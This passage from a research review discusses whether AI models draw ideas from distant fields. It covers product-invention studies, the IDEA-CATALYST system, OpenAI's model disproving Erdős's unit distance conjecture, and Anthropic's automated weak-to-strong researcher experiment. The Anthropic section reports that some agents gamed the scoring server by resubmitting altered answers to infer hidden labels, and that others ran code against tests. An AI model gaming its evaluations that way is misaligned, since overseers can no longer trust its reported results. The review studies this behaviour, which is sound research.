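Liu and colleagues' results also give a reason to doubt that wide reading fully explains the strongest models' advantage. Only those models gained from a source, but they should have gained least if they had read the most and reading were the full explanation. They may instead be better at mapping, that is, at using a remote idea once they have it, rather than at retrieving one.

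The evidence also falls short of the claim because the raters judged how original an idea seemed, and nobody checked whether the ideas from the user-need condition came from another field. A model could produce an unusual backpack using only what it has learned about backpacks. It could also give much the same unusual answer every time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, citing earlier work in which models' output was more uniform than people's. Ten ratings per idea would not reveal this repetition, but a team running many AARs would soon notice it.

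Liu and colleagues also did not test a condition in which the inventor chose the source, such as a prompt to "think of something in another field that might help," which would be level 1 on the prompting scale. A random source is a weak form of level 3, because the model receives something to borrow from but has to work out what, if anything, is worth borrowing. In the condition without a source, inventors had to start from a user's need, which may have kept people close to familiar products, so some of the gain of 0.36 could come from dropping that requirement.

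Consumer products are far from alignment in other ways. The raters were members of the public who could imagine using a sofa, and an inventor succeeds by pleasing people like them. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt at each idea, with no criticism or revision. Nobody built the products, so the feasibility ratings measure only how feasible the ideas seemed to people without expertise. Raters found the more original ideas much less feasible, with a correlation of −0.74 between originality and feasibility.

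The contrast with the radiation puzzle is probably due to the task. The puzzle has very few good answers, so a hint that points people to the source containing them can raise success from 20% to 92%. An open-ended request to invent something has countless acceptable answers, and a source is only one way to reach them. Most alignment problems are closer to the puzzle. The company with the corner-cutting coding agent, for example, can't use an original suggestion unless it works.

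### Taking the jargon out of a research problem

Grant Sanderson suggested that a question's own vocabulary may keep a model within one field. Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration*, built a system called IDEA-CATALYST to get round this. It takes a research problem of one or two sentences, and a language model carries out the following steps:

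1. It breaks the problem into research questions and writes each one twice, once in the field's own terms and once in plain words.
2. It searches the field's papers and judges how far they have answered each question. It then lists the challenges that remain, again in both forms.
3. Using the plain versions, it picks other disciplines that may have faced something similar, leaving out close neighbours.
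4. It searches each discipline using that discipline's vocabulary, and drops the discipline unless most of the papers it finds are relevant.
5. It extracts concepts from the remaining papers and combines them with work from the original field into short, deliberately unfinished proposals.
6. It compares the proposals in pairs and ranks them.

One example is how to make people and AI systems work together well. The question of when an AI should take the initiative and when it should defer to a person becomes "When should control be exercised versus withheld?", which a psychologist, a lawyer or a control engineer could recognise as a question about their own subject. The system took from psychology the finding that people who act together share information and keep changing who leads and who follows, depending on the task and on how predictable the others are.

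Kargupta and colleagues tested the system on 400 published papers that had borrowed an idea from a distant field. They gave the system each paper's problem without the borrowed idea and let it search only papers from before the year that paper appeared. The system ran on Qwen3-14B, a small model by current standards. The model may have seen some of the 400 papers in training, and restricting the search does not correct for that.

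They compared the system with two simpler ones. Free-Form Source Retrieval prompted the model to name fields that might help, whether close to the original field or far from it, then searched those fields and wrote ideas. Guided Dual-Retrieval read papers from the original field first and then had to search distant fields, but it did not restate the problem in plain words or work out what remained unsolved.

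Another language model compared each generated idea with the idea in the real paper and chose the better one on each criterion. The table gives the share of comparisons that the generated idea won, averaged over each system's top one, two and three ideas.

| System | Borrowed concepts more insightful | Idea more novel | Idea more useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-Form Source Retrieval | 23% | 17% | 39% |
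| Guided Dual-Retrieval | 73% | 69% | 67% |
| IDEA-CATALYST | 85% | 83% | 66% |

Kargupta and colleagues report these results as gains of 21% in novelty and 16% in insightfulness relative to Guided Dual-Retrieval, or about 15 and 12 percentage points. IDEA-CATALYST did no better than Guided Dual-Retrieval on usefulness.

The judge is the weakest part of this evidence. It rated the system's idea more novel than the published one five times in six, although researchers had thought each published idea worth a paper. Liu and colleagues used human raters because model judges tend to favour machine-written text. Kargupta and colleagues had a model rewrite the published ideas in the same format as the generated ones, which should reduce that bias but may not remove it. The judge's instructions also included the claim that non-obvious perspectives typically come from fields distinct from the original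 one. A system that searches distant fields would therefore score well for insight partly because of those instructions.

The experiment doesn't isolate the value of plain wording either. When the researchers removed the step that breaks the problem down and searches its field, novelty fell only from 83% to 81%. Removing the ranking step made even less difference. They didn't test removing the plain restatement alone, so the restatement could account for most of the remaining advantage or very little of it.

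Six doctoral researchers also tried the system on problems from their own work. On a 5-point scale, they gave 4.00 for the relevance of its research questions, 3.16 for the insight of the borrowed concepts, 3.22 for the novelty of its ideas and 3.00 for their usefulness. Several said they wanted to read more about concepts it had introduced, but they also found its output wordy. They did not rate the simpler systems, so their scores don't show whether the extra steps helped.

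### Where a model looks when it can choose

The most relevant result for AARs comes from the simplest system, Free-Form Source Retrieval. The prompt asked for fields that might help, and the model could choose any field, but it drew on computer science for 947 of at most 1,200 ideas. Most of the problems also came from computer science, so the model mostly stayed within the field it started in.

Kargupta and colleagues measured idea diversity, meaning how evenly the ideas spread over fields, with Shannon entropy. If a share pᵢ of the ideas comes from field i, and there are k fields, then

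H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and dividing H by log k gives a score between 0, when all ideas come from one field, and 1, when every field contributes equally. With two fields, for example, an even split scores 1 and a split of 90 to 10 scores about 0.47. Free-Form Source Retrieval scored 0.33, IDEA-CATALYST 0.68 and Guided Dual-Retrieval 0.81. The most diverse system was not the one that the judge preferred, so spreading ideas over more fields isn't enough to make them better.

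This finding and Liu and colleagues' suggestion that models range widely without help can both be true, although they appear to conflict. Qwen3-14B is much weaker than o3, and Kargupta and colleagues ran it without extended reasoning. The studies also measured different things, since an idea can seem original to the public without drawing on another field. Kargupta and colleagues provide more direct evidence on whether a model draws on another discipline when it could use only the original one, and in their test it usually used the original one.

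The remedy may be simple. The biggest gain in the table is from Free-Form Source Retrieval to Guided Dual-Retrieval, before IDEA-CATALYST's more elaborate steps are added. Guided Dual-Retrieval adds two requirements, reading the original field first and choosing distant fields, and the experiment can't separate their effects. If the requirement to choose distant fields accounts for most of the gain, a developer could get much of the benefit by adding a sentence to the prompt that forbids nearby fields. That would be slightly more than Alex Tabarrok's "we just haven't asked them" implies, because a gentle request for other fields had little effect here and a firm one had a large effect.

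### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Novelty is easy to rate, but it doesn't guarantee that an idea works. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University tested ideas for both novelty and effectiveness in two linked studies on natural language processing research.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) compared a language model's research ideas with those of experts in natural language processing. More than 100 researchers in the field took part. Some wrote ideas, and others reviewed both sets without knowing which ideas came from the model. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. This is stronger evidence than the public's ratings of sofas, because the reviewers knew the field and the model was competing with specialists.

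The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether those novelty ratings would hold once the ideas were carried out. Si and his colleagues gave each of 43 researchers a randomly chosen idea, from either the human group or the model group. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper about it, which other experts then reviewed. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

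A plausible reason is that a proposal can look novel because nobody has found it practical, and reviewers can't always tell until someone tries it. The strong negative correlation between originality and feasibility in the product study suggests the same thing. That study and the tests of IDEA-CATALYST both stopped at the proposal stage, which is also where the model's ideas looked best in Si's studies. Si's studies used a model from 2024, so the size of the fall may differ for current models. The fall is still a good reason to discount novelty scores for ideas that nobody has tested in an experiment.

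Si's model apparently borrowed from other fields without being told to. Kargupta and colleagues summarise the 2024 study as finding that experts tended to stay within one field, while models drew on other disciplines more often but in superficial or stereotyped ways. Liu and colleagues found the reverse with pickles and cacti. The standard of comparison may explain the difference, since an expert who knows what the borrowed theory would have to predict can find a transfer shallow even if it looks deep next to green paint.

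Testing each idea as it arises can also narrow the search. Kargupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Si and others in which a system carried out ideas automatically. They say this made the ideas more practical but pushed the system towards small refinements within a single field. An AAR that receives a score after every experiment could develop the same tendency, because a borrowed mechanism usually needs some adaptation before it works at all, while a small change to a known method may raise the score on the first attempt.

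No 2026 study appears to have compared ideas for alignment problems produced with and without instructions to borrow from another field, and then tried those ideas out. IDEA-CATALYST comes closest, because its question about when a system should defer to a person also concerns alignment researchers, and one of its six doctoral researchers brought a problem about how susceptible language models are to persuasion. Researchers with such naturally interdisciplinary problems were especially positive about the borrowed concepts, but the study stopped at their ratings and did not try out the ideas.

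## Scientific results credited to models: who chose the connection?

The clearest recent case of a model successfully using a borrowed idea comes from mathematics. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns points on a flat surface, but the disproof uses algebraic number theory. OpenAI also published the prompt, the model's original answer and a rewritten summary of its reasoning, so outsiders can judge who made the connection.

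### Why square grids seemed best

The problem is to find how many pairs of points, among n points on a plane, can be exactly 1 unit apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid with smaller spacing can give more. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* uses a spacing of 1/5 as an example. Each point then has 12 neighbours at distance 1. Four are five steps away along its row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16 such neighbours, since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

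The 16 directions come from factoring in the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. There, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a step on the grid. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i is a step of 4 across and 7 up, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i is a step of 8 across and 1 down. Adding another prime that factors this way, such as 17, doubles the number of directions to 32. But it also lengthens the steps, so the grid has to be bigger, and each new prime is larger than the last. The number of pairs of points therefore grows only as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, and the exponent falls towards 1 as n increases.

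Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. The best proven upper limit, about n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is well above the conjectured one. OpenAI's model showed that for some fixed δ above zero, and for infinitely many n, there is an arrangement with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The model did not calculate δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton University soon showed that it can be 0.014, in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

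### The borrowed technique

Algebraic number theory studies number fields, which extend the fractions by adding solutions of polynomial equations. A field's degree is the number of fractions needed to write down one member. The field of numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions, has degree two.

As OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* explains, Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, while the model kept the same primes and used larger and larger number systems. The model started with a field of degree f containing only real numbers, then added i. In a suitable field, an ordinary prime splits into f pairs of factors, compared with one pair in the Gaussian integers. With two primes and f = 10, there are 20 pairs, and choosing one factor from each gives 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, compared with four in the Gaussian integers.

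There are two complications. First, the factors are ideals, which behave like numbers in factoring but do not always correspond to actual numbers. The combinations of ideals fall into h classes, and only combinations from the same class can be used together, so t primes give at least 2^(tf)/h usable steps. Second, the points have f complex coordinates, so they don't lie in a plane. The model solved this by keeping only one coordinate. Every usable step has length 1 in every coordinate, so it still has length 1 in the plane.

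If h is at most H^f for some fixed H, the proof gives two inequalities:

pairs ≥ ½ × n × e^(γf/2), where γ = t log 2 − log H

n ≤ e^(Bf), where B does not depend on f

The second means f is at least (log n)/B. Substituting this into the first gives at least ½ × n^(1 + γ/2B) pairs, and the exponent is above 1 as long as 2^t is greater than H.

This works only if there are fields of ever larger degree in which the same t primes keep splitting and H stays fixed. Golod and Shafarevich's 1964 work on infinite class field towers provided a way to construct such fields. These towers are endless sequences of fields, each containing the one before. Requiring too many primes to split could make a tower stop. Their theorem gives a limit within which the tower stays infinite, and the model showed that this limit allows enough primes for 2^t to exceed H.

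The new arrangements have more unit distances than a grid only when n is enormous. Understanding AI drew a small arrangement of a similar kind with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while a grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. If C is about 0.69, the value in OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning, an exponent of 1.014 exceeds the grid's only when log log n reaches about 50, which means n has more than 10²¹ digits.

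### What the prompt contained

OpenAI gave the model a problem statement that another AI system had written. The statement defines the quantity to be bounded and requires a full proof or a full disproof of Erdős's bound. It doesn't mention number fields or suggest looking in other branches of mathematics. This prompt is level 0 on the prompting scale, and the model chose the connection.

People did choose the problem, which was one of a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI was using to test the model. The prompt also presented a proof and a disproof as equally acceptable, which may have helped. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

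Gowers and eight other mathematicians wrote a companion paper at OpenAI's invitation, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They report that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people later improved the presentation with an AI tool. That describes the successful run, but OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of problems in the collection or the number of earlier attempts on this one. OpenAI later measured the success rate, and Understanding AI reads its chart as showing that the model solves the problem about half the time with the largest computing budget, so the first success was probably not a fluke.

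OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* gives some idea of how the model reached its solution, though the wording is not the original. The model first looked for a loophole in the question. It then tried adding up every subset of d unit steps in different directions, which gives 2^d points and d × 2^(d−1) unit distances. That is ½ n log₂ n for n points, fewer than the grid gives, so the model dropped the idea. It also considered and dropped finite fields, Fourier methods and the rigidity of frameworks. Then it noticed that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, perhaps of enormous degree, and that this might be a source of counterexamples. The summary reads, "Number fields deserve a closer look," but the model still saw a risk that the extra coordinates would cancel the gain.

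### How people checked the proof

An AI grading system judged the answer very likely to be correct before anyone at OpenAI examined it closely. OpenAI's mathematicians then checked it and sent a draft to outside specialists. One of them, Daniel Litt, wrote that he quickly convinced himself it was correct. The nine mathematicians published a shorter proof that needs only one splitting prime.

Others translated the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version that takes two older theorems as given. Its developers checked both theorem statements by hand against the published sources. The original proof was 18 pages long, but a Lean version that derived the deep theorem behind the argument from first principles needed 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath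 Erdős* (2026).

### Had nobody thought of it?

Number theory had been part of this geometry problem since 1946, because Erdős's grid is a set of Gaussian integers. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from number fields of bounded degree and had made no progress. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

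Sawin explains that people would have given up because, in any single field, the natural generalisation of the grid gives Erdős's bound again. That calculation gives no reason to expect a sequence of larger fields to do better. Tsimerman had therefore already managed the retrieval, at least in outline, but got stuck on the mapping.

The tools had also been used on nearby problems. Hendrik Lenstra had used class field towers to construct codes, and others had used them to pack spheres. *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The result still counts as cross-field transfer, which requires only that the use be new. Quanta Magazine describes the ideas as coming from a distant branch that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Sawin, Thomas Bloom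 and colleagues have since used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks people missed the construction because it was unlikely that a good mathematician would spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, persist with number fields, and also know enough class field theory to recognise that the necessary towers exist. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine authors' combined expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group before the model's proof.

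If Wood is right, the model contributed partly by combining knowledge that many people held separately, and the hope for AARs depends on models doing this. Its persistence mattered at least as much. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, which was already public, could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint. So a weaker model could do the mapping once someone who knew the answer had given it a hint, much like Gick and Holyoak's students.

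Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof as roughly 2^k + t, where k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the expert then takes. The first term is 2^k because someone without the hints could try every possibility, which is about a thousand for ten bits and about a trillion for forty. Gowers guesses that the hints for this proof are fairly short, and that models currently have an advantage on problems like this because they know so much and can try so many things. He doesn't expect their advantage to stay limited to such problems for long.

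Wood notes that the model's paper did not properly cite several closely related earlier works. When a human author leaves out such work, mathematicians assume that the author did not know of it, but they can't assume this about a model trained on most of the literature. Missing citations would also make it hard to tell whether an AAR had made a connection itself or repeated one from an obscure paper.

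### How often this happens

Wood also points out that a published success doesn't show how often models claimed proofs that were wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, provides a better count. For its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Bloom picked 68 significant problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. Nobody knew the answers, so the prompts did not depend on them. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

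Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and bigger budgets, and it solved three more. Some of these successes were repeatable. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, at a cost of between $47 and $271 each. But the five solutions took over $220,000 of computing, or about $44,000 each, and 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced nothing. Astra had to write everything in Lean, which makes the test harder than the one OpenAI's model passed in May.

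The total has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. A model can solve a problem without leaving its branch of mathematics, so the number of connections between fields is smaller than the number of solved problems.

### Results with no published prompt

That release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had given roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it did not publish the prompts, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports. OpenAI's own advisory panel of mathematicians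 had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts. Without the prompts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they contained only the problem or also named a technique to try. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model.

The manuscripts may well include better examples of cross-field transfer than the unit distance proof. For now, they are evidence that the model can solve many problems, but they don't show who chose the connections.

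The same question could arise in a laboratory science. Suppose biologists who had studied an enzyme system for years gave their findings to a model, which then proposed how the system works. The model would have been working at level 3 if the findings already included the central idea, but it might have supplied that idea itself if they were only measurements. To tell which had happened, an outsider would need a dated record of what the biologists shared.

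### Why proofs are a good filter

Searching through unlikely connections works well in mathematics because bad ideas are quick to reject, often before anyone writes a proof. The model dropped its subset-sum idea after estimating that ½ n log₂ n was too small. A biologist might need weeks in a laboratory to reject an equally weak idea.

Lean then checks each complete proof, as a second filter far stricter than the language-model critic in Gwern's loop. It accepts almost no invalid proofs, so the failed attempts in Epoch AI's tests cost money but left no plausible-looking invalid proofs for a mathematician to read.

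Lean checks only that a proof establishes a given statement. A person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question and that the answer is new and worth having. Translating proofs into Lean also takes a lot of work. Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

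### Which alignment questions have such a filter

Researchers can check the answers to some alignment questions fairly directly. If a model proposes an input that should make an AI system ignore its safety training, a team can run the input and see whether it works. If researchers have trained a hidden objective into a test model, they can compare an auditing method's answer with the objective they trained in. Claims about code or very small networks can sometimes be formally proved.

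It is usually easier to check that a safety method fails than that it works. Erdős made a claim about every arrangement of points, and one family of exceptions refuted it. Likewise, one missed case refutes the claim that a monitor catches all sabotage, even if it has caught a thousand others. So borrowed ideas for breaking safety methods should be easier to filter than borrowed ideas for building them.

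No comparable test can directly score the hardest questions, such as whether a model is honest about matters people can't check, or whether a training method will still work on a far more capable system. Self-other overlap is an intermediate case, because the burglar test is easy to score but a good score may not mean the model is honest.

A formal proof in Lean could confirm the arithmetic of random audits and fines, but not that a trained coding agent responds to penalties as a taxpayer does, which is the part of the transfer most likely to fail.

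Researchers can also reject good ideas because of small experiments. At about 1,300 points, the number-field arrangement has fewer unit distances than the plain grid, so a researcher who scored it by counting would have dropped it. The proof showed that the arrangement is better at sizes nobody could test. An alignment method that helps only in very large systems would look just as poor in a small trial, and researchers would usually have no proof that it works at larger scales.

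## Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment: nine agents with and without assigned directions

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of automated alignment researchers (AARs) on an alignment problem that a program can score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares two teams of nine agents. Each agent on one team received a different starting direction, while those on the other team received none. The comparison gives some idea of how widely agents search without assigned directions.

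### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To study this in advance, researchers use a small model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the capable system. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, describes the usual procedure. Researchers train the small model (the weak teacher) on a task. The teacher then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the larger model (the strong student) trains on those labels. Another copy of the larger model trains on the correct labels, which shows how well the student could have done.

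The student sometimes ends up better than its teacher. It may already have learned much of what the task requires in pretraining, so that even flawed labels are enough to bring this out. It may also just learn to copy the mistakes. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the possible improvement the student achieved:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

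Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the copy trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.25. At a PGR of 0.97, the student would be right 79.4% of the time. A student worse than its teacher would have a negative PGR.

In the experiment's main task, a model judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion.

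### 800 hours of work, and one score

Each agent was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with its own isolated workspace. It could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code with the other agents, and send its student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the workspaces. They gave the agents working versions of earlier methods but did not prescribe a sequence of steps, because doing so had made agents perform worse during development.

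Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents with assigned directions reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The contest was somewhat uneven because the two authors were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and learn something about the test questions from each score. Some changed their answer to one question, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from whether the score went up. On a coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs against tests instead.

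Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught cheating, but none of the authors had predicted these tricks. A high PGR score can come from a good method or from a flaw in the test, so a PGR server is a much weaker filter than the proof checker Lean.

Testing the methods on new tasks is a better check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such tests for two methods. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human baseline for code. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

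Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the result is weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences too crudely, and warn that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

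### What a vague direction added

The assigned directions were only a few words long. In *Import AI 454*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the technical report's description of them as "very ambiguous and short". One direction was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, or drawing out what a model knows without using labels. Another was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a third was to give some training examples more weight than others.

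Agents with assigned directions improved faster and finished with higher scores. The team without directions still reached a PGR of a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. But its agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model trains on its own predictions.

According to Clark, choosing the directions was "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". But Chen, Wen and Kirchner later found, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that human directions did not help on other alignment problems.

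With only one team of each kind, luck could explain part of the difference. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports eight runs of a research agent on one task, all with the same model and starting point. Their scores levelled off between 68.3 and 100, and adding much more computing did not close the gaps. Wen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their diversity measure by resampling the agents within each team. That method cannot measure how much a second team would have differed, especially since teammates read one another's findings.

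The directions also contained some human judgement about what might work. Nine agents given random directions from a textbook would have spread out too, and their score would show how much of the benefit came from spreading out rather than from the researchers' choices.

Some independent evidence suggests that spreading out helps. *FML-bench* (2025) compared several agent designs on a set of machine learning research tasks. Among designs using the same language model, those that explored more varied approaches tended to score better. Variety was not decisive when one design ran on different models, and skills such as reasoning and writing code also mattered.

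### Measuring the collapse

To follow how far each team had spread, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families:

- self-training
- ensembles, which combine several models
- distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs
- data filtering
- confidence weighting
- changes to the loss function
- unsupervised elicitation
- curricula, which put training examples in a chosen order
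- methods that use the model's internals
- evolutionary methods
- other

At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in which the agents were working. Kargupta and colleagues used the same measure for academic fields, but here it is in bits and is not divided by its maximum.

If nine agents work in nine different families, each family's share is 1/9 and the entropy H is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Now suppose that six work on self-training, two on ensembles and one on distillation. Then

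H = (6/9 × 0.58) + (2/9 × 2.17) + (1/9 × 3.17) = 1.22 bits

H bits convert to an effective number of families, 2^H, which is easier to picture. The spread-out team has nine effective families. The crowded team has about 2.3, although its agents are in three families, because two of those families have very few agents. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) makes the same conversion for its agents' proposals.

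In the experiment, entropy fell quickly in the team without directions, while assigned directions prevented this collapse. The maximum possible entropy also falls late in a run as agents stop. With five agents left, it is 2.32 bits, however varied their work. Wen and colleagues left out the points with fewer than five agents, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

The choice of families matters more for cross-field transfer, because all but "other" are kinds of machine learning method. A team could score the full 3.17 bits without using any idea from outside machine learning, and a method inspired by the immune system might be classified as ordinary data filtering. High entropy therefore shows that the agents tried different kinds of method, but not that they drew on different disciplines.

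### Ideas in advance, and findings by accident

Agents copying successful teammates caused only part of the crowding. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began, and that pool also leaned heavily towards self-training. More sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew without eliminating it.

Agents that worked from this pool did much worse than agents with vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed, as the model's ideas did when Si and his colleagues had researchers carry them out. An agent with only a vague direction could drop a bad idea after a small test, while agents committed to the pool kept using computing time on ideas after early results had counted against them.

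Asking a model to list promising ideas for Gwern's daydreaming loop could skew the loop as it skewed this pool. Gwern's proposal draws concepts at random, which gives no advantage to the ideas a model tends to produce, though those ideas could still reappear when the model writes up the link between two concepts.

In another development trial, Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings among agents. The first was a database that agents could search by keyword. The second was a remote service meant to support more flexible searches, but agents still sent it keyword-like queries. The third, copying every finding into each agent's workspace, worked best. Agents could then browse, and they came across relevant results that they would not have known to search for. Wen and colleagues compare this to researchers who read broadly and find connections that a targeted search misses.

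A keyword search only works for someone who already knows the right word, and even a shared word can mislead, as "control" does because safety engineering and AI safety use it differently. Browsing avoids this problem when the collection is small enough to read. These agents browsed a few days of one another's work on one problem, but the whole literature of economics would be too much for an agent to read. These lessons also come from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

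The researchers found that language model agents have one advantage over a simple evolutionary search program, which keeps or drops an idea according to its score alone. If training fails because a setting is wrong, the program may abandon the entire approach. An agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again, so it is less likely to discard a borrowed idea too early.

### Where the discovered methods came from

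Several of the agents' methods use ideas that began outside machine learning. The method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 treats the teacher as a noisy channel, a communication line that sometimes garbles messages. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, then combines the teacher's label with the student's initial prediction.

Suppose the teacher says that reply A is better, and the student initially gives A a 30% chance. On examples like this one, the teacher says "A" 70% of the time when A really is better and 40% of the time when it isn't. Bayes' rule gives

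(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.43

so the student trains on a label of 43% for A instead of a confident "A". If those two rates were 95% and 5%, the label would be 89%. After training, the method uses the student's improved opinions to estimate the teacher's errors again, and repeats the process.

The noisy channel comes from communications engineering, where Claude Shannon analysed it in 1948. The alternating estimates come from statistics, where Philip Dawid and Allan Skene used them in 1979 to work out how often individual doctors were mistaken when nobody knew the right answers. Their problem resembles the weak-teacher problem, and machine learning researchers have long used the technique to correct labels from crowds of paid workers.

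A second method, with a PGR of 0.68, refers to minimum description length, a principle Jorma Rissanen proposed in information theory in 1978. Under this principle, the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest total description of the explanation and the data. The agent reasoned that examples on which the teacher is confident contain the most compressible structure. Its method trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate.

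The procedure never calculates a description length. It is a curriculum that starts with the clearest examples, which was already a standard technique. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had also applied description length to neural networks in 1993. This transfer is as superficial as Liu and colleagues' pickle-green cars, though it produced a reasonable score.

A third method, which reached 0.93, makes real use of its borrowed mechanism. It first looks for a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates better replies from worse ones, and uses that pattern to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. After a short round of training, it makes small random changes to the student, tests each change and its opposite, and moves the student towards the version that performs better.

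"Better" here means confident and consistent. A student that gives reply A an 80% chance when A comes first should give it the same 80% when A comes second. This test needs no correct labels. The score of 0.93 is for the whole combination, so it doesn't show how much the evolutionary step contributed.

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in Berlin in the 1960s, borrowing mutation and selection from biology to improve engineering designs. By 2017, OpenAI researchers were using these strategies to train neural networks.

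All three ideas therefore did come from other fields, but people had brought them into machine learning years before the experiment, and an agent could have found each of them in that field's literature. Wen and colleagues call some of the agents' ideas "alien". Their example is a method that scores each training label partly by whether similar data points have the same label, but it too uses standard tools, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours.

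No one asked either team to look beyond machine learning. The agents without directions were at level 0 of the prompting scale, and their crowding is evidence against the view that a widely trained model will search widely without being told to. The other team's directions named approaches within the field, so they don't fit the scale's higher levels. Their effect shows that a few words can change where an agent looks, but nobody has shown that "look in control theory" would have worked as well on this problem.

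### The same ideas for everyone

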